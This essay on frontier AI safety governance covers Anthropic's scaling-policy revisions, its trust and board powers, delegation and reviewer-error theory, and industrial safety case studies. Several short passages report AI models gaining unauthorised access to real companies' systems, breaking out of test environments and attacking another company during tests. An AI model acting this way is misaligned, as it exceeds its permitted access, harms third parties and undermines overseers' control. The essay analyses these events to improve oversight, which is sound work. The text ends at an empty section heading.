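In May 2026, Anthropic rewrote the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons in version 3.3 of the policy. The company said the new wording fitted the danger better, but it is hard to tell from the wording alone whether the threshold became stricter.

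The company has had the most difficulty with the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Version 3.0 set it at the point where a model could compress two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this might mean doubling the progress of AI or only doubling the output of researchers, and version 3.1 settled on the first. The difference is large because each year's gains multiply those of the year before. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and makes the software three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Two such years compressed into one would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

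In July, Anthropic narrowed the rule so that fast progress would not meet the threshold if it was steady or slowing, even if progress would have been much slower without AI's help. It wanted the threshold to mark the start of *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems at an increasing rate. The change could have been a sensible correction or a way to postpone an awkward finding, and there was soon some evidence about which it was.

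*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic first told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it told them that it had met the threshold, judging by its rate of progress and what it expected of future models. The day before, it had stated that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably had not. An estimate by the non-profit METR lends some support to the 10 November statement. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's models had improved on certain tasks about twice as fast in 2026 as in earlier years, and that AI's help with research might explain about 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic declared the threshold met despite having adopted the narrower definition four months earlier.

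The declaration does not necessarily trigger a full outside review. The policy requires one when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out important information. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the research threshold. But the company based its November conclusion on its overall progress and on models it had not yet built, so it could argue that no existing model is highly capable. The trust could settle the matter by asking for an outside review, which it has been able to do since April.

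### The promise Anthropic dropped

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still included a promise not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless the company's safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. Version 3.0 replaced this promise with two sets of plans, one that the company would carry out whatever its rivals did, and a stricter one that it recommended to the whole industry but would not follow alone.

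The gap between what Anthropic recommends for every developer and what it plans to do itself is widest for AI that can automate research. At that point, Anthropic thinks every developer should be able to show that even a malicious insider, including the chief executive, could not use its models to cause a catastrophe. Its own plan for that stage is to log all critical development work, start ambitious security projects, test its models and defences, and publish the results. These are substantial tasks, but the plan does not oblige anyone to stop if the results are bad.

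The policy still requires Anthropic to delay in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close behind. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a good case for its safety, and Anthropic has to match them. Neither situation looks likely while several companies are within months of one another and not all of them publish much. The duty is therefore least likely to apply in a close race between companies with uneven safeguards, which is when haste is most dangerous.

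Anthropic defends the change by arguing that one company cannot make the world safe by stopping. If it paused while others continued, it argues, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its influence and its ability to study the most advanced models. The company acknowledged in the policy that this had not yet happened, but it changed the rule because it thought the situation likely enough to prepare for.

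*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum written in a personal capacity, adds that the old promise was never as firm as people thought. Anthropic could always revise the policy, and earlier versions had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. This is correct, but it also weakens the case for the rewrite. If Anthropic could already drop its commitments in a race, it could have waited until it needed to. It would then have had to announce that it was going ahead with a particular model without the safeguards it had promised. Under version 3.0, it can go ahead and explain its reasons in a Risk Report.

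Outside opinion was divided. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, concluded that honesty about constraints was better than a promise the company would not keep. GovAI's staff valued the new reports but noted that they still relied largely on Anthropic's account of itself, and feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own rules. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, listed the loss of the unilateral commitment among Anthropic's recent failings. He also criticised a separate framework the company wrote to comply with new laws, because it contained no binding rules on internal deployment.

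Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended both documents as necessary for flexibility in a long reply to Calvin that thezvi reprinted. He also pointed to what the company had given up for safety. It had its first models of the powerful Mythos class in February 2026 but kept them from general release until June, when its defences against cyberattacks were stronger. He thought the delay had probably lost Anthropic much of a lead of several months. The company also blocks so many biology questions that competitors advertise their laxer filters.

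These drawbacks are real, and they count in favour of Amodei's judgement, but Calvin's complaint was about what would restrain the company if its leaders judged differently. A promise that the chief executive can set aside whenever he thinks it wise gives little protection if he is wrong, so the protection has to come from the people who can overrule him.

### The trust, the founders and the board

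Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time in November 2026, and its prospectus set out who holds power over management. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint and remove four of the company's seven directors, according to Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (2026). The seven co-founders, who include Amodei and his sister Daniela, the president, hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. This lets them choose the other three directors and outvote all other shareholders on most proposals.

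Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with no financial interest in the company. Their special shares carry votes for directors but no right to profits. The trustees in late 2026 were Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health organisation and chairs the trust; Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, an astrophysicist. Kahn's *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist to the trust that controls its board* (2026) reports that the fifth seat was empty because Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge, left it in August to become an Anthropic executive.

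Cuéllar's move was open and may have been good for the company, but it shows that a trustee's financial independence can end the day they accept a job. The founders also helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law professor whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, called the arrangement a gamble on the character of five people. None of the four current trustees has a background in building AI models, so they depend heavily on Anthropic's briefings and on any outside reviewers they ask for.

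The board's safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to the Reuters report in The Standard. Both come from outside management. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, last revised before the share sale, Risk Reports go to the whole board, and the committee has no role of its own. The stock exchange exempts Anthropic from the usual rule that an independent committee should nominate directors, because the trust controls most board seats. Daniela Amodei sits on the nominating committee.

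### If the trust objects to a release

Suppose Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the release of a powerful new model in two weeks, but the trustees read the analysis and think the safeguards are too weak. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule requiring management to defer to the board on such a question, let alone to the trust. The trustees would have to use the powers they already have.

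| What the trust can do | How long it takes | Would it stop the release? |
|---|---|---|
| Advise against it | A telephone call | Only if Amodei agrees |
| Ask for an outside review | About five weeks: up to one to share the report and 30 days for comments | No |
| Refuse to approve the Risk Report | Immediate | Probably, but only if the report relies heavily on the danger from other companies' models |
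| Ask its four directors to overrule Amodei | As long as it takes to hold a board meeting | Yes, if all four agree |
| Replace directors who refuse | As long as it takes to find willing successors | Only once the new directors have voted |

NDTV Profit points out that the trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly. It has to persuade the directors, who owe duties to shareholders as well as to the public. Anthropic is a *public benefit corporation*, a legal form that requires directors to balance profit against a stated public purpose. The LessWrong discussion argued in 2023 that its board could therefore dismiss a chief executive for safety reasons, at great cost to shareholders, and still win in court if it had followed a reasonable process. No court has tested this at Anthropic.

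If the board already had four sympathetic directors, the trust could probably stop the release within days. If one of them sided with management, that director and the founders' three would form a majority, and the trust would need to replace that director before the two weeks were up. The trustees would also have to learn of the release in time. They get regular briefings on training and testing, but the policy does not require management to notify them before each release.

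The trust's objection could still be useful if it came late. Anthropic runs its models on computers that it controls or rents, so a new board could withdraw the model, much as Waymo can take its cars off the road. The board could not undo what users had already done with the model, however, and if the danger lay in training it or using it inside the company, the objection might come months too late.

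A board can also have the legal power to remove a chief executive but be unable to make the removal last. OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman in 2023, but employees revolted and investors applied pressure. He returned four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him left. Anthropic's trustees have a stronger legal position, since the founders and investors cannot vote out the directors the trustees appoint. But employees could still threaten to leave, and if the trust had never used its power before, its first use would come in the middle of a crisis.

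OpenAI has since accepted a more direct rule on paper. According to Stokel-Walker, its 2025 agreement with California's attorney general gives its safety committee explicit authority to halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own thresholds. Anthropic could similarly let the trust or the board's safety committee suspend a release for a fixed period while the full board considers it. The trustees would then not have to threaten the directors' jobs to get a few weeks' delay.

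### How Anthropic acted in 2026

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained access to real companies' systems without permission during tests (Protos' *Anthropic bans users from bullying Claude* gives the date). Somebody had accidentally given the models internet access, whereas OpenAI's models had broken out of their test environment that month, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*.

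Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents were best understood as the result of this misconfiguration and were not evidence that the models had bad goals. It later backed away from the letter, and Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the matter better. The explanation was accurate but incomplete, since a safe model would presumably not enter a stranger's computer just because it could. Treating the incidents as a setup error also made them the responsibility of the people who configure tests, when the people who train models may have had as much to learn from them.

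In mid-August, Anthropic said that the safeguards described in a 186-page report made it unnecessary to pause work on its most capable models. OpenAI announced a pause a few days later. Anthropic's position had shifted by 31 August, when it disclosed in a post on its alignment and security work that it had halted cyber evaluations by outside parties and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. These measures were narrower than OpenAI's, but they covered the kind of work in which the July incidents had happened.

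In September, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down and committed Anthropic to *embedded evaluators*, outside experts with access similar to an employee's. At the end of November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the evaluators had begun work. They should be able to see much that a redacted Risk Report leaves out. METR, an outside group, had already questioned the methods behind a Risk Report while agreeing that the risk was low, according to thezvi. Access alone does not let evaluators stop work, so their influence depends on what they can publish and on whether the board and the trust read it.

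In the November essay, Amodei also announced that Anthropic would delay its next model. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account that nevertheless quotes the announcement, reports that Anthropic moved the model's *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, from November to January. The company wanted the six weeks or more to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. It also put new frontier releases on hold until it could detect misuse better. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

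Anthropic has also barred any newly trained model that advances the frontier from helping to develop later models during its own first 14 days, except in safety work. This gives people some time to study the model before it helps build its successors. Amodei wants Congress to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on all developers. Fourteen days is short for finding subtle faults, but the rule has the advantage of applying automatically, without anyone having to notice a problem and argue for a stop.

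The delay came at a useful point, before the company had spent large sums on a training run that it would be reluctant to abandon. It also gave competitors time to gain ground. Google had released four frontier models since mid-October, and Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a field where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But he presented the delay as voluntary, and it fits neither of the situations in which the policy still requires Anthropic to wait. The episode is good evidence that the present chief executive will slow down when he sees a reason to, but weak evidence of what would happen if someone else at Anthropic saw a reason and he did not.

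### Learning or erosion

Anthropic had good reason to revise its policy, since it was written in 2023 for models that did not yet exist and was bound to contain mistakes. The Space Shuttle's managers also had good reasons for most of their individual waivers. But a waiver leaves the original rule in place, so people can count the exceptions, whereas a revision to Anthropic's policy replaces the rule, and later decisions comply with the new one.

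The company's review of its first year shows how hard the two are to distinguish. Its public log of changes (Anthropic, 2026) lists four ways it had fallen short by October 2024. It had completed one round of tests three days late and replaced some of the specified tests without updating the policy. Some evaluations had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and one group of tests had not been designed to provide the required safety margin. Anthropic began to track the missing techniques more carefully. In the other three cases it changed the rule, doubling the interval between tests, clarifying the wording about replacing them, and dropping the fixed margin.

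Anthropic's reasons were respectable, since testing every three months had forced teams to hurry and nobody knew how to calculate the margin reliably. But a company that was gradually lowering its standards could give the same reasons, because rules that get in the way of work usually have real flaws. A record of whether each model released under a new rule would have passed the old one would help tell the two cases apart. If nearly all would have passed, the revision probably just removed needless work. A rule change is much more suspicious if it comes shortly before a model would have broken the old rule. The change to the research threshold looks fairly good by this test, since Anthropic narrowed the threshold and then declared it met.

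The record also needs to include small changes. Version 3.0 had "separate internal reviewers" criticise each Risk Report, whereas version 3.4 requires only that Anthropic seek comprehensive internal feedback. The policy's own change log lists an April revision to how the company uses such feedback, while the public log for the same date lists two other changes and some "smaller edits for style and clarity". The new wording may make no practical difference, but whether a reviewer is separate from the authors is substantive, and anyone relying on the public log would have missed the change.

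Anthropic already keeps a better record of its safety goals. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) preserves each old goal with its original wording and deadline. In February, for instance, the company set out to build an internal system that would find ways around its biological weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders it pays for finding them. It was moderately confident of succeeding by January 2027, and it reported success in October 2026 after comparing the system with several months of outside attempts. Anthropic sets its own goals and judges whether it has met them, so an early finish may mean that the goal was easy. Even so, outsiders can see what it promised and when.

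Anthropic could treat its rules in the same way, by publishing the evidence behind each revision and any objection from the trust. At present the board approves revisions in consultation with the trust, and the public sees only the result. The yearly outside review will not fill this gap, because it checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether they have become weaker.

The pretraining delay would be a good place to start. Before January, Anthropic could publish a list of the security and alignment work it must finish before training begins. People could later check whether it had finished the work or changed the list.

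## Which decisions to keep central and how to delegate the rest

Anthropic reserves its largest safety decisions for two people, while Waymo lets engineers on night duty take its cars off the road. Both arrangements can be sensible, because approving a new risk requires different knowledge from stopping a danger that has already appeared, and allows a different amount of time to think.

The table compares who held four powers in the six cases in late 2026.

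| Case | Sets the requirements | Grants exceptions | Accepts the risk | Can stop the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA | Technical authorities that do not depend on the project for money | The technical authority that owns the requirement | Programme manager, once the technical authorities concur and the people exposed consent | A technical authority, by refusing to concur, unless the Administrator overrules it |
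| British military aviation | Military Aviation Authority | Military Aviation Authority | The duty holder at the level the risk calls for, or an operational commander in an emergency | The duty holder or the regulator |
| Boeing and the FAA | FAA | FAA | No single named person; the FAA approves a design largely on findings by Boeing staff | FAA, by withholding certificates or limiting production |
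| Waymo | Safety Board, on proposals from the owner of each test method | Not published | Safety Board | Engineers on call, or the Field Safety Committee |
| OpenAI | Company leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Company leadership | Chief executive or a person they designate | Chief executive or board; for training runs, also several senior reviewers under the September guidelines |
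| Anthropic | Board, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Board, by revising the policy | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two officers, or a majority of the board |

At NASA and in British military aviation, anyone who wants an exception to the rules has to ask someone who is not responsible for the schedule. OpenAI's leaders accept the risk and also control the rules and exceptions. Anthropic's board must approve any change to the rules, which is a real check, but the two officers who accept the risk also propose the changes.

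At Boeing and the FAA, no one person was clearly responsible for judging whether the remaining danger in the 737 MAX was acceptable. An organisation can safely divide the work behind a safety decision among hundreds of people if one of them still has to judge the overall risk.

### How many people should have to approve

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) assumes that everyone who judges projects sometimes accepts a bad one and sometimes rejects a good one. It compares a *hierarchy*, in which a project needs approval at every level, with a *polyarchy*, in which any one decision-maker can approve it alone. With the same people, a hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects but also rejects more good ones, so adding a reviewer whose approval is required can make a decision safer while also blocking good projects.

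Suppose two independent reviewers each pass a dangerous release 20% of the time and block a safe one 10% of the time. If both must approve, they let through 4% of dangerous releases (0.2 × 0.2) but block 19% of safe ones, since both approve a safe release only 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). If one approval is enough, they block only 1% of safe releases but let through 36% of dangerous ones.

The table applies these rates to 1,000 releases, of which 50 are dangerous.

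| Rule | Dangerous releases passed | Safe releases blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 20%, or 10 | 10%, or 95 |
| Both of two must approve | 4%, or 2 | 19%, or about 181 |
| Either of two may approve | 36%, or 18 | 1%, or about 10 |
| Two of three must approve | 10.4%, or about 5 | 2.8%, or about 27 |
| Both must approve, but the second copies the first half the time | 12%, or 6 | 14.5%, or about 138 |

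Requiring a second approval prevents eight more dangerous releases but blocks about 86 more safe ones. Ignoring the second reviewer's time, this is worthwhile if a dangerous release does more than about eleven times as much harm as blocking a safe one. If only one release in a thousand were dangerous, that threshold would rise to about 560 times. A second approval is easily worthwhile for an airliner's flight controls, but not for the colour of a warning light.

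Sah and Stiglitz later extended the analysis in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988) to cover how large a committee should be and how much agreement it should require. In the example, three reviewers deciding by majority make fewer mistakes of both kinds than one reviewer, but they pass more dangerous releases than two reviewers who must both approve.

OpenAI's September guidelines go further by letting any one of at least three senior people veto a training run. Three independent reviewers as good as those in the example would pass only 0.8% of dangerous runs but block 27% of safe ones. Real reviewers' error rates are unknown, but a company that stopped so many safe runs would be under strong pressure to weaken the vetoes.

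When staff can ask a second expert after the first refuses, either expert can approve something dangerous, which few organisations would allow in a written rule. FAA employees described Boeing doing something similar by taking disagreements to friendlier managers at the agency. Anyone who reconsiders a refused request should therefore at least be told about the first reviewer's objection.

### When the second reviewer adds little

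The 4% figure holds only if the reviewers make their mistakes independently. If the second reviewer copies the first in half of all cases, the pair pass 12% of dangerous releases, midway between one reviewer's 20% and two independent reviewers' 4%, and block 14.5% of safe ones. Copying halves the safety benefit of the second review, but the company still pays for both reviews, and its managers may believe that only 4% of dangerous releases get through.

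Even diligent reviewers can make the same mistakes, because they may read the same summary, rely on the same faulty test or want to please the same manager. Extra signatures would not have produced the heat data NASA lacked for Starliner's thrusters. Discussion can also spread an error, and *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems* (Sah, 1991) warns that people can contaminate one another's information. An easy precaution is to have each reviewer write down a conclusion before hearing anyone else's. OpenAI's dissent report partly does this by requiring its writer to estimate the risk separately.

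AI reviewers can share mistakes even more heavily. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI models classified 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 of them, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The paper converts the average correlation between the models' errors into an equivalent number of independent judges:

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

Here *n* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation. Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. The two reviewers in the copying example have a correlation of 0.5, so they are equivalent to about 1.3 independent reviewers.

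The nine models classified text, so the result does not directly measure how well AI can review safety evidence. But OpenAI already has AI investigators check alerts from its automated detectors, and it would need to know how often the investigators and detectors miss the same problem. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) applies Sah and Stiglitz's problem to such committees and considers errors whose correlation differs between good and bad proposals. If reviewers tend to miss the same dangerous releases but disagree about safe ones, requiring another approval will mostly block safe releases.

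### An oil company that left safety to its units

A company with several sites has to decide whether each site may judge its own risks. Monteiro, Hopkins and Frutuoso e Melo (2020), in *How do organizational structures impact operational safety?*, studied an oil and gas company whose production units operated much like separate firms. They attended meetings, interviewed staff and read company documents in 2016 and 2017.

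Each unit's general manager was responsible for production, schedules, costs and safety, and was also the safety manager's boss. Head office could advise, set standards and audit, but the units could make safety decisions without it. Only one person in the corporate safety department did technical work on preventing major accidents, and the researchers say this person had "an impossible workload". The units' human resources managers, unlike their safety managers, answered to head office.

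In the first of three situations the researchers describe, two facilities in different units each lost the backup pump from a safety system. Staff at one facility treated this as a change in risk, analysed it and paid for a temporary supply. Staff at the other filled in the forms, decided that losing a backup was not a "change", and carried on for almost two months. The regulator found out during an inspection and shut that facility down until it repaired the pump or assessed the risk.

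The second situation involved a waiver of a revised company standard, which required onshore crews to separate gas from the fluid coming out of a well and burn off the gas. One production unit's contract did not provide enough burning equipment, so its managers let a crew release the gas into the air, with portable detectors as the only safeguard. They did not consult the specialists who had written the standard, and they had approved three similar waivers within two months. On the day of the accident, nobody monitored the gas. It ignited two hours after work began, and the fire severely injured two operators.

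The third situation ended better. To save time before maintenance shutdowns, units were replacing bolts one by one on pipe joints still under pressure. Two senior executives suspected that crews were taking shortcuts in these periods and asked the corporate safety staff to look for them. A safety expert found that the company's bolting procedure left out important requirements from the engineering standard it was based on. The executives immediately suspended the practice, despite expensive delays. The researchers praise the executives but argue that a company should not depend on having such people at the top.

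In the second part of the study, Monteiro and colleagues propose that safety experts work in the units but answer to senior specialists in an independent reporting line to the top of the company. An expert can then see the equipment every day without depending on the production manager for a good appraisal. BP adopted a similar structure after its 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico and gave the specialists defined rights to intervene in operations. NASA applies the same principle to its technical authorities, who work near projects.

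One company is a narrow basis for a general rule. The researchers chose this one because it had decentralised safety so heavily, and they did not compare its accident record with that of a more centralised firm. A local team also made the careful decision about the first pump. The faulty bolting procedure came from a more central body, a technical department that served the whole production business and passed the mistake to the units.

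The study therefore supports independence more strongly than centralisation. The decision on the gas waiver needed someone who understood the standard and had no production target to meet, but that person could have worked either at head office or at the well.

### Information and delay at Millstone

*Striving for safety* (Flach, Carroll and colleagues, 2015) puts more weight on local authority. It uses the Millstone nuclear power station in the United States to examine how communication and decisions affect safety. Cost pressure at the plant had led to maintenance backlogs and low morale, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was receiving about 50 allegations a year from employees. The commission became much more active in 1996, when it learned that *Time* magazine was preparing a story about the harassment of staff who had raised safety concerns. It required the plant to show that all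 three of its reactors, which were already shut down, complied with the rules before restarting them.

The plant's new managers then had to fix problems they did not yet understand. They disciplined the head of the oversight department over long-standing failings, but many employees saw this as an attack on independent oversight. Managers had to correct some decisions, for instance by offering two contractors their jobs back after dismissing them for raising concerns. Rebuilding trust took time, and until then managers could not count on hearing about problems.

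Like Leveson, Flach and colleagues treat safety as a problem of control. If information travels slowly, people may respond too late, or keep adding corrections before seeing the effect of the last one. Flach and colleagues therefore argue that authority should match access to information. When only some people can see a fast-moving local problem, they should be able to act on it without waiting for permission, within goals set by their superiors.

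Their other case shows why some problems need to be studied across many sites. Slips are a common cause of injury in fast-food restaurants, and many restaurants use floor cleaners that work only with cold water. In an earlier study of 36 restaurants, 62% of the employees who used these cleaners reported mixing them with warm or hot water. One restaurant has too few falls to reveal a pattern, and a manager can easily blame each fall on carelessness. The researchers found the problem by combining data from many restaurants, and even then only by accident.

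The Millstone analysis reuses a 2001 case study and does not measure any delays at the plant, so it illustrates the theory but does not test it. The history also does not fully fit the theory. Millstone's workers saw the trouble first, but the owners responded only when a regulator and a magazine made them. The workers lacked both authority and an independent route to someone who would act.

### What belongs at the centre

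The oil company and Millstone studies conflict less than they appear to. Monteiro and colleagues limit their argument to managerial decisions that need planning and investment. The second oil facility ran without its backup pump for almost two months, so its staff had plenty of time to call an expert. Flach and colleagues argue for local action mainly where waiting would be dangerous. Perrow's dilemma is hardest when a decision needs both a wide view and an immediate response.

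A decision should usually stay central if its effects reach well beyond the team making it, if nobody can reverse it, or if the danger shows only when data is combined. The release of a powerful AI model often meets all three conditions. A local team should be able to pause work, tighten limits and report a concern without permission, provided stopping is reasonably safe. Requests for exceptions to safety rules should go to someone independent of the unit making them, though that person can work nearby.

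Centralising a decision also makes the organisation depend more on a few people's ability. Sah compares this to giving all one's savings to a single investment manager. The average return may be the same as with many managers, but the results will vary more, and one very bad period can leave too little to recover from. He also notes that coordination causes delays, which probably do more harm when conditions change quickly.

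Sah's argument for spreading authority works only if each decision-maker can lose no more than a share of the total, so it doesn't apply when any one team can harm everyone. If ten teams can each send software to a whole fleet, and each has an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster each year, the chance of at least one disaster a year is almost 10%. Splitting the fleet so that each team controls a tenth of it would limit the damage from a single mistake, much as dividing the sky into sectors does in air traffic control.

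### Conditions for delegating

Sound delegation needs a clear scope, a competent person, enough resources, freedom from schedule pressure, reliable reporting and a practical way to withdraw the authority. None of the six cases fully meets all of these conditions.

Whoever delegates a decision has to specify what ends the delegation as well as what it covers. Boeing's delegated staff kept their certification work on MCAS after the company made the software much more powerful. Britain's risk grid does better because it moves a growing hazard to a more senior duty holder, but this works only if people close to the work recognise the change. Staff at the oil company's second facility failed to do so. Someone outside the team should therefore check a sample of the cases the team decided not to refer upwards.

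Someone competent to make one safety decision may not be competent to make another, however senior they are. The British regulator's checks on future duty holders help, but they cannot stop someone from handing crucial work to a less able subordinate, as the leader of the Nimrod team did. A letter of delegation should therefore also state which decisions its recipient must make personally.

Besides their independent funding, NASA's technical authorities need enough engineers to question a project's evidence and the means to order a new test when that evidence is poor. Without these, they can refuse to concur but may be unable to explain what is wrong. This is a practical concern because NASA's workforce is shrinking.

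How free a person is from schedule pressure depends heavily on who sets their goals and judges their performance. Monteiro and colleagues found that when an employee formally has two bosses, the one who does this usually has more influence. OpenAI's head of safety has a veto but reports to an executive who is also responsible for research, so the veto is poorly protected from schedule pressure. It would be much better protected if a board committee approved the person's appointment, pay and dismissal.

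Waymo has an advantage in reporting because it monitors its cars on the road, whereas the FAA had to rely on Boeing's staff to raise concerns. But Waymo's slow response to the school-bus violations suggests that data is useful only if someone is required to review it and respond within a set time.

Withdrawing delegated authority works best if an organisation can take back only part of it. Anthropic's board can overrule or dismiss the chief executive, but directors may hesitate to start a crisis over one doubtful release. The FAA took back a single task when it stopped Boeing from certifying finished 787s, and returned it after a trial. A board could similarly require its own approval for one type of model or training run until management fixed a problem.

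### What AI companies put in writing

Outsiders can rarely watch these decisions being made, so they often judge AI companies by their published safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of these frameworks for the organisation SaferAI. It rated each framework from 0% to 100% on each of 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "may consider".

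The criteria cover how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they govern these decisions. The median governance score was 20%. Anthropic scored 49%, the Emirati company G42 38%, OpenAI 35%, Google DeepMind 12% and Cohere, in last place, 7%. A company that adopted the best provision in any framework for each governance criterion would have scored 75%, so companies could improve a great deal by copying one another.

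Anthropic and OpenAI had different strengths:

| Governance provision | Anthropic | OpenAI | Best of the twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive in charge of risk | 75% | 0% | 75% |
| Committee that advises management on risk | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Internal audit | 25% | 0% | 50% |
| External audit | 75% | 50% | 90% |
| Risk committee on the board | 25% | 90% | 90% |
| Oversight body outside the board | 75% | 0% | 75% |
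| Ways for staff to speak up safely | 90% | 25% | 90% |

Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for rules for deciding whether to go ahead with a model, but most scored much lower on arrangements for challenging that decision. Seven scored 10% or less for having people who could challenge management, and seven scored zero for internal audit. No company promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

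These scores are based on what companies wrote. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may have good practices it does not publish, or may break promises it has published. The percentages are also less exact than they look, since reasonable scorers could disagree about whether a vague paragraph deserves 25% or 50%. The researchers disclose that SaferAI had helped G42 write the framework that came second on governance.

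The criteria mostly test whether a document describes a process, not whether the process is good. OpenAI scored 90% for its advisory group and 90% for its board committee, but neither had to approve the testing that led to the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic scored 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer, although Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the officer was supposed to make decisions or challenge them. They assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since replaced, so its scores do not apply to the current rules.

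Governments have begun to give these documents legal weight. A company can show that it complies with the European Union's AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires it to give the EU's AI Office a risk-management framework that meets set criteria. California requires large developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it, though it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

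Such penalties could make companies keep their promises, but could also encourage them to make vaguer ones. Google DeepMind's earlier framework named three councils with a role in governing risk, and the next version replaced them with an "appropriate governance function". Outsiders would find it much harder to check whether an unnamed function had reviewed a model than whether a named council had.

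## Restructuring at once or reforming step by step

An organisation that has worked out which safety decisions belong at the centre can move to that structure all at once or step by step. Neither pace is safe in itself. Britain's Ministry of Defence weakened its airworthiness checks through large mergers, while the FAA handed over the certification of the 737 MAX a few tasks at a time.

### The argument for small steps

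In *The science of "muddling through"*, the political scientist Charles Lindblom (1959) imagined an official who has to make policy on inflation. The official could list every value at stake, from full employment to the protection of small savings, decide how much of one is worth how much of another, and then compare every possible policy, including the abolition of markets. Or he could aim to keep prices level, compare the few policies that come to mind, choose one, and expect to try again when it only partly works. Lindblom thought the first method was possible only for very simple problems.

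Reorganising safety work is complex because managers cannot list all the informal arrangements that grew up around the old structure, such as an engineer who always rings a former colleague before signing off. Small changes made one at a time disturb fewer of these arrangements at once, and they make it easier to tell which change caused a later problem.

Comparing only a few options can miss important consequences. According to *Assessing incrementalism*, Lindblom's answer was that every important value has a watchdog, so somebody will object if a policy neglects it. Inside a company, safety has a watchdog only if someone has the time to notice problems and the standing to object. The oil company in the previous section had one overworked specialist in major accidents at its head office. Lindblom's argument therefore works best in organisations that already have the independent safety staff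 many reforms are meant to create.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave another reason for caution in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve this. He advised choosing options whose mistakes show up quickly, do limited damage in the meantime and cost little to undo.

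Reorganisations have the same difficulty. A company can easily cancel a merger of two teams in its first week. If a missed hazard shows two years later that the merger was a mistake, undoing it is harder, because the specialists may have left and their successors may never have worked in separate teams.

### When trial and error fails

Yehezkel Dror, an Israeli political scientist, argued in a 1964 reply to Lindblom that Lindblom's theory gave officials a respectable excuse for inertia. Dror thought small steps were good enough only if present policy was broadly satisfactory and neither the problem nor the means of dealing with it changed much. An organisation whose safety structure has just contributed to people's deaths fails the first condition. Frontier AI developers have trouble meeting the other two, because their models' abilities and the methods for testing them can both change within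 months.

According to *Lindblom's lament*, by 1979 Lindblom was claiming that most policy problems could be tackled only in small steps. He meant this both as a description of how people make policy and as advice on how to make it. The description gives little support to the advice, since organisations may take small steps because larger ones threaten somebody's job or budget.

Trial and error also requires an organisation that can survive its errors and learn from them. If each of fifty small changes carries an independent 1% chance of an irreversible disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 40%. Dividing a reform into smaller steps reduces this danger only if each step can also do less harm.

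In a 1993 chapter, Edward Woodhouse and Collingridge amended Lindblom's method to deal with such objections. In their version, *intelligent trial and error*, decision-makers first protect against the worst outcomes, then keep their choices flexible and actively look for early evidence of mistakes.

The drone company from the first section could use this method to test a new way of approving landing software. It would first make sure the operations controller could still ground the fleet. Then it would use the new procedure in one town, have the old reviewers check a sample of the approvals, and set a date for deciding whether to extend the procedure.

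The method depends on someone knowing what the worst outcomes are. OpenAI had prepared mainly for the release of a dangerous model, but its models attacked another company during a test.

### Two theories of changing structure

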